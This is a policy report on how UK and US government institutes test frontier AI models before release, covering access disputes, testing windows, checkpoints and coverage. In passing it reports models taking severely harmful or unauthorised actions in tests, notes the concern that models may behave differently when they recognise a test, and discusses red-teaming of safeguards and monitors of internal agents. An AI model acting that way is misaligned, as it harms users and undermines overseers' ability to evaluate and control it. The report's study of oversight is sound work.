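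The testers confirm the main points made by the companies, which have an interest in appearing cooperative. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* says both companies provided the "in-depth model access" its work required, including non-public tools and details of their safeguards. NIST reports that the companies made concrete security improvements as a result of CAISI's research and evaluations. These accounts mostly describe black-box access to models, combined with substantial information about their protections. This suits a search for ways around safeguards, but it would be much less useful for finding out whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

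In 2026, a CAISI spokesperson described the agency's partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic as ongoing under updated memoranda, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Edwards reports that developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, but CAISI may not have had such versions for all of its evaluations.

### Mythos 5.1

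Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September 2026. The Financial Times then reported that the company had not let UK AISI test the model before release, although comparable American organisations had received it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The FT described this as the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch.

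UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, has since confirmed the lack of access in a letter to a parliamentary committee, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. The institute also wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had the model, as The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports. Anthropic announced that it was limiting Mythos 5.1 to "a set of U.S. organizations" and working with the US government to expand access, according to Stan (2026), *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*.

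The reason is less certain. Some British officials suspected that Anthropic had acted at the US administration's request but had no confirmation, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language summary of the newspaper's article. In August CNBC had reported that the US government was approving the partner lists for Anthropic's and OpenAI's restricted models, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, though the White House called participation voluntary.

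Later events made the officials' suspicion more plausible. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI pending an American review, and traced the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) says the request came two days after the launch of Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. But a senior American official told Politico that the same policy applied to "every new frontier model".

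If so, it should have covered both Mythos 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that UK AISI tested Astra before its release that same month. The two cases are compatible if American agencies had finished with Astra in time. Butcher writes that a White House order prompted Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1, but the other evidence shows only that this is likely. Security concerns after the Mythos 5 incidents are another possible explanation.

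On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). Butcher attributes the change to lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. Narayan confirmed the next day that the institute was testing the newest models. He named Google's Gemini 4 Argon but did not give a full list, so it was unclear whether Mythos 5.1 was included. He also warned that a country relying on others' technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

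UK AISI had the staff, money and cyber ranges to test Mythos 5.1 before release, but could not do so because it had no access to the model. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the decision not to give the institute access a "worrying precedent" and noted that it has more overall capacity than CAISI, according to The Next Web.

The institute could have learned something from Claude Fable 5.1, the generally available version of the same underlying model, but Fable's safeguards block some of the sensitive biology and cybersecurity work that Mythos allows. According to Ticong, Anthropic found severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs with Mythos 5.1, down from roughly 80% with Mythos 5. UK AISI had seen Mythos 5 take unauthorised actions in its own tests, but it could not check the reported improvement before Mythos 5.1's release.

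## Testing windows before release

UK AISI had no time with Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. For three earlier Anthropic models, it had between three working days and eight calendar days. The EU's code of practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most tests.

### Notice, working days and testing hours

Developers and testers do not always measure the length of a test the same way. Calendar notice runs from the tester's first access to the launch. The testing window ends earlier, when the findings are due, leaving the developer the remaining days to fix what the testers found. Weekends reduce the number of working days, and setup, broken connections and report writing reduce the hours left for testing.

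UK AISI began testing Claude Opus 4.5 on 13 November 2025 and tested it for eight days, according to the system card (the developer's published safety report), as quoted in miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. Anthropic released the model on 24 November, 11 days after testing began. The 13th was a Thursday, so the eight days included six working days. If testing ended on the following Thursday, Anthropic had one full working day before the Monday launch. A developer might tighten a filter in that time, but retraining the model would take much longer and produce a new version that also needed testing.

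miclchen notes that OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini gives 15 days for METR's testing, while METR gives three weeks. Both figures are probably right, since three weeks contain 15 working days.

Automated tests can run through nights and weekends, so a short window restricts them less than it restricts work by staff. Three days allow up to 72 hours of running time. But running UK AISI's 107 agent tasks five times each at the full token budget would require about 103,000 tokens a second to finish in three days, compared with 44,000 in a week. The developer could supply more capacity to reach the higher rate, but it could do little to shorten a single long attempt. If an agent takes 2,000 steps and each step takes 20 seconds, the attempt lasts about 11 hours, however many other copies are running. Staff can therefore read the result, change the prompts and try again only a few times in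 three days.

### Published windows for state testers

The window lengths in the next table come from miclchen's list, which quotes system cards and testers' reports. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research for the list, and miclchen spot-checked and corrected it. The later rows list models for which the length is unclear or the tester had no access.

| Model | Release | State tester | Window before release |
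|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | UK AISI | Access seven days before launch, with less than a week to test |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | UK AISI | Eight days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | CAISI | One week, including at least two to three days of red-teaming |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | UK AISI | Three working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | CAISI | One week |
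| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | UK AISI | Tested, length unclear |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | UK AISI | Tested, length unclear |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | UK AISI | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | US agencies | Reviewed under a scheme allowing up to 30 days, length unclear |

The only testing windows of known length are for Anthropic's models, so the table cannot show whether other developers give government testers more time. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 lists UK AISI's tests of the model's cyber safeguards, but miclchen includes only tests with a published duration and has no entry for them. *Claude Opus 5*, by thezvi, provides evidence that the institute tested Opus 5. It quotes the institute's findings, which put the model slightly behind Mythos 5 in cyber tests.

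The stated periods may also leave out some of the institute's work. Anthropic's *System Cards* for Opus 4.5 (2025) and Opus 4.6 (2026) both place UK AISI's testing in the chapter on alignment, which covers problems such as deception and sabotage, so the institute could have had separate periods for other tests. The cards list CAISI's red-teaming under biological risks, and the Opus 4.6 card has a separate entry for its cyber assessment, so the one-week figures probably describe the biological work.

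Private evaluators often get similar periods. METR had six days with OpenAI's o1-preview in 2024 and seven with GPT-4.5 in 2025. It had much longer with GPT-5, which miclchen considers the longest documented access among recent models. METR received a first checkpoint on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on 1 August, and OpenAI released the model on 7 August. METR therefore had 20 working days before the release, about 17 of them before it shared its results. Even this period reaches the EU's figure only if the days after the preliminary results count as testing.

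Charnock and colleagues say that testing windows range in practice from no access before release to more than 20 business days. They add that testers with three weeks or less usually lack the time to design new methods, adapt old ones or repeat failed tests. Every known window in the table was three weeks or less.

### An eight-day window, day by day

The next table shows how a state tester might use eight days, starting on a Thursday as UK AISI did with Opus 4.5. It assumes that staff have already written the tests and outlined the report, and that the developer provides working access on the first morning.

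| Day | Work |
|---|---|
| 1 (Thursday) | Connect the model to the test software, check the version and safeguards, and run a few familiar tasks |
| 2 (Friday) | Try different prompts and tools, then choose settings for the weekend |
| 3–4 (weekend) | Run the automated tests, including long agent attempts, with an engineer on call |
| 5 (Monday) | Read transcripts, repair broken tasks and adjust the prompts; experts begin red-teaming |
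| 6 (Tuesday) | Continue red-teaming and repeat the corrected tests overnight |
| 7 (Wednesday) | Read the new transcripts, finish red-teaming and draft the findings |
| 8 (Thursday) | Check the findings, send them to the developer and answer questions |

This is a respectable test, with two rounds of elicitation, a full set of automated runs and three days of red-teaming, which is close to what CAISI had with Opus 4.5. But it has very little slack. If the connection fails on Saturday morning and nobody can fix it until Monday, the tester loses its longest uninterrupted period of computing and may have to drop the second round.

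With three working days, the tester would probably manage one round of elicitation, one set of runs and a hurried check. A recent test of a similar model would help a lot, because the software would already work and the tester could reuse some of the prompts. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 only ten weeks after Opus 4.5, so UK AISI had earlier work to build on.

Eight days is too short to build a new test unless the test is very simple. Apollo Research, a private evaluator, faced this problem with Opus 4.6. It received one checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and another two days later, then declined to give a formal assessment because the experiments it needed would have taken too long to develop, according to the system card that miclchen quotes.

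A human uplift study is also a poor fit because of the number of people it requires. A standard formula gives the number of participants, n, in each group:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the success rate with existing tools and p₂ the rate with the model. The 7.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. If 20% of people succeed with internet search and 40% with the model, the study needs about 80 people in each group. A tester could recruit and brief all 160 in advance, then give them a written exercise of a few hours during the window. Grading would take up most of the remaining days. A study that requires weeks of laboratory work by participants could not finish before launch.

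Fine-tuning might just fit into eight days if the training examples were ready and the developer had set up access by the first day. Staff could start the training on Friday and test the result on Monday. But one attempt may fail because of poorly chosen settings, and a tester would have trouble running enough further attempts in that time to tell whether the settings were at fault or the model lacked the ability. The extra work would also take staff time from the main tests.

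### The checkpoint problem

A tester can get more time by starting earlier, but the developer will still be changing the model. The released version may be more capable or have different safeguards. Several of the cases above involved pre-release versions. UK AISI received an early snapshot of Sonnet 4.5, METR tested an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, and SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, examined two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5 between 2 and 9 April 2026.

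Versions of the same model can differ greatly in ability. The newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed UK AISI's cyber range twice as often as the older one, so a report based only on the older checkpoint could have substantially understated the newer one's ability.

Later snapshots of a model are not better at everything. Anthropic found that some snapshots of Opus 4.6 did better in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests, while others did better in cyber or autonomy tests. It had seen the same pattern with Opus 4.5. The company therefore used the highest score from any snapshot in each area in its final assessment. An outside tester with a single snapshot can't do this. Suppose snapshot A scores 60 in biology and 40 in cyber, while snapshot B scores 45 and 55. Anthropic would record 60 and 55, but a tester with only A would report a cyber score 15 points lower.

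Combining the highest score in each subject across snapshots is a cautious way to judge what the training process can produce. It is less useful for judging the released product, which may score below the best snapshot in every subject. A tester who wants to advise on release also needs to examine the final candidate, even after spending weeks on an earlier version.

Repeating a small sample of tests on the final version would catch a large change but could easily miss a moderate one. By the same formula, detecting a rise in the success rate from 50% to 60% takes about 384 attempts on each version. UK AISI's 71 cyber tasks, with five attempts each, give 355, which is close. This is only a rough guide, because the formula assumes that all attempts are independent, and attempts at the same task are not. At the institute's average of $10 an attempt, 384 attempts on the final version would cost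 about $3,800, which even CAISI could afford for important models.

The expert work is harder to repeat. If red-teamers spent three days finding ways around the safeguards of an early checkpoint, they can quickly check whether those methods still work on the final one, but new methods may work too. The developer can help by telling testers what it changed between versions, since adding a filter calls for different checks than training the model for another month.

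### Access during development

Repeated access would let testers start early and still examine the final version. They might receive one checkpoint six weeks before launch, another at three weeks and the release candidate in the last week. They would do most of the elicitation and any new tests early, and use the final week for rechecking and reporting. If the first checkpoint showed an unexpected ability, specialists would have more than a month to design a test for it.

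Developers have given outsiders access to models still in development. OpenAI let red-teamers use snapshots of GPT-4o from early March 2024, roughly two and a half months before its launch on 13 May, according to the system card that miclchen quotes. Anthropic has reported giving CAISI and UK AISI its systems at several stages of development. It is less clear how often the two bodies received new versions or how long they kept them.

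Testing each checkpoint takes staff time. If ten people spend six working days on the first, they use 60 person-days. If the second takes half as much work as the first and the third a quarter, the total is 105 person-days, 75% more than a single test. A team with enough staff for 20 single tests a year could then test only 11 models. Some of the early work may also be wasted, because the developer could abandon the checkpoint or change it so much that the results no longer apply.

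The tester also has to keep its secure systems open for longer and fit its work around several developers' training schedules. Repeated access would therefore suit UK AISI better than CAISI, which has far fewer staff. A small centre might reserve it for models that a developer expects to be a large advance, and accept that developers will sometimes be wrong.

### The American 30-day provision

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that could give US agencies much longer testing windows. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer could let agencies examine a "covered frontier model" early. This preview could last at most 30 days and would come ahead of the model's planned release to "other trusted partners", such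 as operators of critical infrastructure. The order rules out any mandatory licence or clearance before release.

An earlier draft of the executive order, from May, allowed up to 90 days for review, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Trump withdrew that draft partly because of its longer review period, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Signs Order Inviting Voluntary Review of Frontier AI Models*.

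Thirty calendar days contain 20 to 22 weekdays, so the full American period would roughly match the EU code's 20 days. But the EU code sets a minimum and the American order sets a maximum, so a developer that gave agencies three days would still comply with the order.

The provision covers only models that cross a classified threshold for cyber capability, so a model could pose a serious biological risk and still fall outside the scheme. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models cross the threshold, after consulting other officials. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the NSA's role in both setting and applying the standard. Developers may ask for a decision during a model's development, so the classification need not use up any of the 30 days.

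The administration finished the framework by its deadline of 1 August, a White House official told Semafor (*White House silent on public release of its AI framework*). Officials planned to brief companies on 4 August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that in mid-October the text was still unpublished and it was unclear which models it covered. Agencies have used the process at least once. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had submitted GPT-6 Astra, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Neither side has to disclose a review, so the public may not learn how much of the 30 days agencies normally use.

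According to The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), three unnamed sources told Axios that new models sit in secure environments during the review, that company employees have limited use of them for 30 days, and that open-source models are exempt. This account is second-hand and deserves some caution. If it is correct, a developer that takes part could lose much of a month's internal work with its best model.

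The scheme may also be less voluntary than the order suggests. On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals. The company disabled both models for every customer to comply. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that officials had already tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. After that, a developer has a strong reason to grant the full 30 days when asked.

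A longer American window can shorten the British one. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes the American preview as exclusive and ahead of all other partners. If UK AISI had to wait until the 30 days were over, it would have only the time left before launch to test. Giving both governments access on the same day would avoid the problem, but Conner lists sharing with foreign governments among the questions the unpublished framework leaves open.

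### Developers' case for short windows

Longer windows cost developers money and take up staff time. Charnock and colleagues accept that long tests need more oversight from the company and may delay a release. They also accept that a model can change so much in 20 business days that the results no longer apply to the released version. A short test of the final version avoids that problem and gives customers and governments some assurance without delaying the launch.

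Delay can also harm the people testing is meant to protect. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* notes that Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers. A review before any release to trusted partners could postpone such discoveries by a month, and attackers may find some of the same flaws in the meantime.

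Developers can also reasonably doubt that governments would make good use of more time. Rajeev Gupta, co-founder of the cyber insurer Cowbell, told Infosecurity Magazine that the government "simply isn't equipped" to oversee frontier models on its own. Charnock and colleagues assume that the number of testers stays constant, so a longer window brings more expert hours. But at a small centre with several models waiting, a second week might add very little if the specialists had to move on to the next one.

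The usual reply is that a few days is too short even for well-prepared testers. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi objects that outside testers get "only days" with the model while Anthropic increasingly relies on Claude to evaluate Claude. That reliance makes independent testing more valuable, because a mistake in Anthropic's automated tests could otherwise go unnoticed. Apollo's decision not to assess the model is stronger evidence for this reply, since it shows that a specialist with nearly two weeks' notice could not do the work it considered necessary.

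The delay to release is a good reason not to add a month of testing at the end of development, but a weak reason to deny testers earlier access. Developers already test several snapshots before choosing a release candidate. State testers could work on some of those snapshots in parallel, which would take a few engineers' time and add some security risk. They would then need perhaps a week with the final version, plus a few days for the developer to fix problems and for testers to check the fixes. Those last days might delay a launch, but without them testers could report a serious problem too late for the developer to do more than mention it in the system card.

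It is harder to avoid delaying defenders when the government must finish its review before partners get the model. Agencies could let a few software maintainers use the model to look for flaws in their software during the review, under the same security rules as the testers. That would make the government's preview less exclusive, and any leak would be more serious because testing was incomplete. Starting to patch earlier might still be worth the risk if the model is especially good at finding vulnerabilities.

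## How many released models are tested

Longer testing windows overlap more, so a state tester that spends more time on each model may have to leave others out. That lowers its coverage:

Coverage = relevant released models tested ÷ relevant released models

Outsiders can't reliably calculate how many released models UK AISI or CAISI has tested. Neither body publishes a full list, and people can reasonably disagree about which models to count.

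### Six launches in September 2026

Early in September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna followed on 22 September, according to Kelly. These are six products from two developers, but Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. A tester could treat those two as one model when measuring capability, but has to test their safeguards separately.

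It is just as hard to say how many of the six UK AISI tested before release. The institute tested Astra but had no access to Mythos 5.1. The government has not given a full list, so the status of the other four is uncertain. The institute could have tested anywhere from 17% (one of six) to 83% (five of six) before release. The upper figure is probably too high because, according to Kelly's article, Anthropic declined twice in a month to submit a model.

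The number of released models tested also depends on the date of the count. By 12 October the institute was testing the newest models, so its coverage may have been much higher a month after launch than at launch.

A model counted as tested may not have been through every kind of test. UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after its agents took unauthorised actions in the summer. It resumed most activity around 1 October, according to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Several of its teams spent part of the pause tightening internet controls and building real-time monitoring. The test of Astra probably overlapped with the pause, so the institute may have counted the model as tested without running its riskiest cyber tests on it.

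### What the governments disclose

In January 2026 an MP asked whether UK AISI had received early access to the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta, as it had to Google's Gemini 3. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, replied that the government "does not give a running commentary" on models being tested or on access to them, citing commercial and security sensitivities (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). He gave similar answers about xAI's Grok in February (Parallel Parliament, *Grok*, 2026) and again in March.

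The government names some models when it has good news. *Artificial Intelligence* (Westminster Brief, 2026) reports that in June a minister told the House of Lords the institute was one of a handful of organisations with early access to Mythos and Fable. Officials later named Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. Anyone who compiled a list from such statements would overestimate the share of models tested, because ministers have less reason to mention models the institute missed.

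Both governments have published totals, though none is recent.

| Date | Body | Published total |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | UK AISI | 16 models |
| October 2025 | UK AISI | Over 30 models |
| December 2025 | UK AISI | More than 30 models |
| April 2026 | UK AISI | Over 30 models |
| May 2026 | CAISI | More than 40 evaluations |

The first figure comes from *Our First Year* (Ilott and Leung), and the second from a written answer in *Artificial Intelligence* (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The institute's director, Beaumont, repeated the second figure that December in *Our 2025 year in review* (2025), and Narayan repeated it to MPs the following April. By then the institute had also tested at least Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, so "over 30" was a minimum that had not been updated.

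If the total was between 31 and 35 in October 2025, the institute tested 15 to 19 models in its second year, about as many as in its first. Its technical staff grew considerably over roughly the same period. The extra staff may have worked on deeper tests, new cyber ranges and research, which a count of models doesn't measure.

The British total also includes older models. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models released from 2022 onwards, but the institute did not exist until November 2023, so staff must have tested some models long after launch, probably to provide a baseline for newer ones. Ilott and Leung also mention regular tests of publicly available models.

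A single exercise can also cover many models. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that the institute had tested 22 anonymised models with 1.8 million attempts to break their safeguards, exposing more than 62,000 harmful behaviours. Beaumont gives the same 62,000 figure for a red-teaming exercise the institute conducted with Grey Swan, an AI security company. If all 22 models count towards the "more than 30", a large part of that total may come from one exercise that tested only how well agents resist attack.

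### Forty evaluations and thirty models

CAISI's total counts evaluations rather than models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports "more than 40 such evaluations" just after a sentence about tests before release, assessments after release and "other research", so the total may include all three. Some of the 40 were of advanced models that developers had not released by May 2026. Those tests may be very useful, but they don't increase the number of released models tested.

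One model can also account for several evaluations. CAISI's biological and cyber work on Opus 4.6, for example, could count as one evaluation or two. If CAISI counted each model once, 40 evaluations would cover 40 models, but they would cover only 10 if it counted two subjects separately and tested two checkpoints of every model.

Adding the British and American totals would count some models twice. The two bodies tested OpenAI's o1 together, and in July 2026 the AI Security Institute announced a joint assessment of the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

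Neither government appears to have published a later total. In late November 2026, the newest assessment on NIST's page for CAISI was of GLM-5.2, a model released in June. CAISI has since stopped publishing its assessments, so the public mostly learns of its recent tests from the press. For example, Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the company took it offline in June.

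Six months after the end of each year, a state tester could publish how many models it had tested before release, how many afterwards, and in which subjects. Commercial secrecy is a good reason not to announce tests as they happen, since that would reveal developers' launch plans. It is a much weaker reason to withhold an annual count, because customers would already know about nearly all of the models by then.

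### How often one developer releases models

Anthropic's launches give a partial measure of release cadence, because the dates are public and UK AISI's involvement is fairly well documented.

| Launch | Model | Tested by UK AISI before release |
|---|---|---|
| 29 September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes |
| 24 November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes |
| 5 February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Yes |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Yes |
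| 9 June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Yes |
| 24 July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Yes |
| 1 September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | No for Mythos 5.1 |
| 22 September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Unclear |

These eight launches span 358 days, an average of one every 51 days. The last three gaps were 45, 39 and 21 days. The table is not a full catalogue and may omit smaller launches from earlier in the year, which would make the acceleration look greater than it was. Any omissions would also make the true average gap shorter than 51 days.

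UK AISI tested at least six of the eight models before release. It kept up with the main launches of Anthropic, a very active developer, for nearly a year, and lost access while it still had the capacity to test more. Anthropic has been unusually open about outside testing, so coverage of xAI or Meta could be much lower.

### Nine releases in 30 days

Suppose that developers release nine frontier models in 30 days, which is September's six plus one each from three other companies. If each model has an eight-day testing window, like the one UK AISI had with Opus 4.5, the average number under test at once is:

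9 releases × 8 days ÷ 30 days = 2.4 models

Launches cluster, partly because developers respond to their rivals, so a tester with three teams, each able to handle one model, may have less spare capacity than it seems to. Suppose that two testing windows open on day 1, one on day 3, one on day 12, three on day 19, one on day 21 and one on day 23.

| Days | Models under test |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | 2 |
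| 3–8 | 3 |
| 9–10 | 1 |
| 11 | 0 |
| 12–18 | 1 |
| 19 | 4 |
| 20 | 3 |
| 21–22 | 4 |
| 23–26 | 5 |
| 27–28 | 2 |
| 29–30 | 1 |

The tester still needs an average of 2.4 teams, but for four days it needs five. With only three, it can test six models for the full eight days. One of the models that arrive on day 19 has to wait a day and gets seven days of testing. The last two arrivals have to wait until day 27, so one gets two days and the other gets four. The three teams would still be idle for about a third of the month, because a team that is free on day 11 can't test a model that doesn't arrive until day 23.

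A formula that the Danish engineer A. K. Erlang devised for telephone exchanges gives a more general answer. If a is the average number of models that would be under test with unlimited teams, and c is the number of teams, the share of models that find every team busy is:

(aᶜ ÷ c!) ÷ (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᶜ/c!)

The formula assumes that windows open at random and that a model goes untested if no team is free. The next table applies it to nine releases a month and to five, the number left if the tester skipped four minor versions. Skipping them reduces the average number of models under test from 2.4 to 1.3.

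| Teams | Share missed with nine releases | Share missed with five releases |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 46% | 28% |
| 3 | 27% | 11% |
| 4 | 14% | 4% |
| 5 | 6% | 1% |

Skipping the minor versions helps a three-team tester slightly more than hiring a fourth team would. A compromise would be to give each minor version a three-day test, which brings the average to 1.7. The risk is that versions are classed as minor before anyone has tested them, and a developer may give a minor version number to a model that has improved greatly in one dangerous subject.

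Real launches are more clustered than random ones, so the true shares would probably be higher. Teams are also less independent than the formula assumes. Ilott and Leung wrote that UK AISI could run several testing exercises at once, and automated tests are easy to run in parallel. But if five models arrive together and the tester has two virologists, the same two people have to work on all five.

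Five teams of ten would need 50 people, which is half of UK AISI's technical staff and about as many people as CAISI could plausibly employ in total. Longer testing windows would require far more staff. If every model had the 20 business days (about 28 calendar days) in the EU's code of practice, the average number of models being tested at once would rise to 8.4.

### Models and changes that launches leave out

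A developer's staff may use a model for months before customers see it, and some models never go on sale. An internal model can cause harm if someone steals it or if it acts outside its instructions on the company's systems. Some of CAISI's 40 evaluations covered unreleased models. UK AISI has tested the monitors that developers use to watch AI agents inside their companies. Testing monitors may be a better use of its time than testing every internal checkpoint, since one good monitor can cover many models.

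Developers also change models after launch. They may retrain a model, loosen a filter that blocks too many harmless requests, or give the model a larger token budget. Each change makes the original test a little less relevant, although the model still counts as covered. If each of the nine models had two important updates and each update needed a two-day check, the checks would add 36 days of work to the original 72.

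New tools can improve an old model without any change to its weights. On SWE-bench, a test built from real software problems, the *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares models that have only basic tools with agents that use the best scaffolds built by outsiders. In late 2024, these scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40%. New models with basic tools usually failed to match the previous generation's best agent, so free software could sometimes have improved performance more than a new model did. The institute's more recent tests suggest that this gap is narrowing, but it could not tell whether the change would last.

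Government testers often start work on an open-weight model only after it is released, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. They can then take as long as they like and retrain the model freely, but attackers can do the same from the day it is released.

### Whether low coverage matters

Critics usually complain that government testers cannot keep up because developers release too many models. One reply is that most new risk comes from a few leading models, so testers can safely ignore many of the rest.

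The reply becomes more precise if each model is weighted by the new risk it brings. Suppose that two of nine releases each account for 35% of the month's new risk and the other seven share the remaining 30%. A tester that examines only those two covers 22% of the models but 70% of the risk, while a tester that examines everything except one of them covers 89% of the models but only 65% of the risk. These weights are invented, and nobody can measure the real ones well, but the example shows why a high count can be a poor goal. On this view, UK AISI could leave more risk unexamined by missing Mythos 5.1 than by missing several minor versions.

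The reply has decent evidence behind it on capability. Citing external data, the *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts open models four to eight months behind the best closed ones, and the joint British and American assessment found that Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models in cyber tests. If that lag holds, a good test of today's best closed model also gives early warning of what anyone will be able to download within a year. Governments could use those months to prepare, even if they never tested most of the models in between.

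The reply is weaker for safeguards. An attacker needs a model that is capable enough and easy to misuse, not necessarily the most capable one. Suppose a crime requires a model that scores at least 50 on some test, and three models score 90, 70 and 60. If an expert needs 100 hours to defeat the first model's safeguards, 40 for the second's and five for the third's, a sensible attacker will choose the third. A tester that had examined only the highest-scoring model would report that misuse takes 100 hours.

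For some kinds of malicious request, the institute found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to break the safeguards of two models released six months apart. It found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. This makes Narayan's refusals to discuss Grok a bigger problem than if only the leading model mattered, because outsiders can't tell whether the institute has checked the safeguards of every developer whose models are capable enough to be dangerous.

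The number of models capable enough to be misused also keeps growing. Last year's leading model remains just as capable after a better one replaces it, and it may stay on sale with older safeguards. A tester can keep up with the frontier by examining perhaps two or three new models a month, if developers grant access. To track the risk of misuse, it would also have to recheck the safeguards of every sufficiently capable model still in use, and neither government has published evidence that its testers do this.

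## Choosing which risks to test and how thoroughly

Government testers can't examine every model or look for every danger in the models they do examine, so they have to choose which risk areas to test and how much elicitation to give each one. The same staff cover all the areas, so more elicitation in one area usually means testing fewer areas.

### How the two governments choose risks

In *Early lessons*, the AI Security Institute (AISI) gave three criteria for choosing risk areas: how much harm the risk could do, whether government has special expertise in the area, as it does in national security, and whether anyone else was already doing the work. AISI's *Our Research Agenda*, from May 2025, adds a preference for risks that the most advanced models make much worse. A fraud that search engines already make easy would rank low on that criterion.

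Avoiding duplication makes it harder for the institute to do another of its jobs, checking developers' claims independently. Developers already test their models for cyber and biological dangers, but those are the results a government most needs to verify. The institute has kept testing for both, so it seems to give a risk's severity more weight than avoiding duplication.

The agenda lists six risk domains: cyber misuse, dual-use science (research help that could also serve a weapons programme), criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. In early 2026 AISI also began hiring a team to study how people could lose control of AI agents. It said in the job advertisement that risk models for agents were far less developed than those for cyber or chemical and biological threats.

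AISI's published work leans towards cyber. Of about 40 posts it lists between February and late October 2026, at least eight measure models' cyber abilities, while two are labelled chemistry and biology and two are labelled human influence. These counts are a poor guide to how much biological testing the institute does, because it keeps most details of that work secret.

CAISI's remit of cyber, biological and chemical risks is narrower. NIST calls these "demonstrable risks", a phrase that seems to fit harms a tester can show with a concrete task, such as breaking into a server, better than gradual changes in what users believe. According to NIST, CAISI also runs rapid assessments of Chinese models, tests of how easily an attacker can hijack an agent, and automated tests of software, reasoning and mathematics. For the hijacking tests, it built an imitation of Google Workspace and filled it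 with thousands of realistic files. Because CAISI no longer publishes its assessments, outsiders can't see how it now divides its time.

A broad label such as "cyber" can also hide gaps in testing. The AI Security Institute found that a model's performance varies greatly between cyber subjects, so a low score in one is weak evidence of low ability in the others. The institute therefore tries to start from a specific path to harm, such as an attack on a power grid, and test the abilities an attacker would need.

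### What testers delay or leave out

Harms that can be measured only in trials with people are the hardest to test for in the time before a release. UK AISI studies them mostly as research on its own schedule. For example, it measured persuasion by comparing participants' political views before and after they talked to a model. These studies take so long that developers may have replaced the models by the time the results appear.

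The AI Security Institute has also tested whether models help non-experts write instructions for recovering a virus in the laboratory. It reports that people using frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol as those using only the internet, with a confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, the same odds ratio would put the frontier-model group at about 54%. An automated test of the model's knowledge could not have measured this effect, because people may ask the wrong questions or misunderstand a good answer. For cyber risks, a similar comparison for less skilled attackers was still listed as future work in the 2025 agenda.

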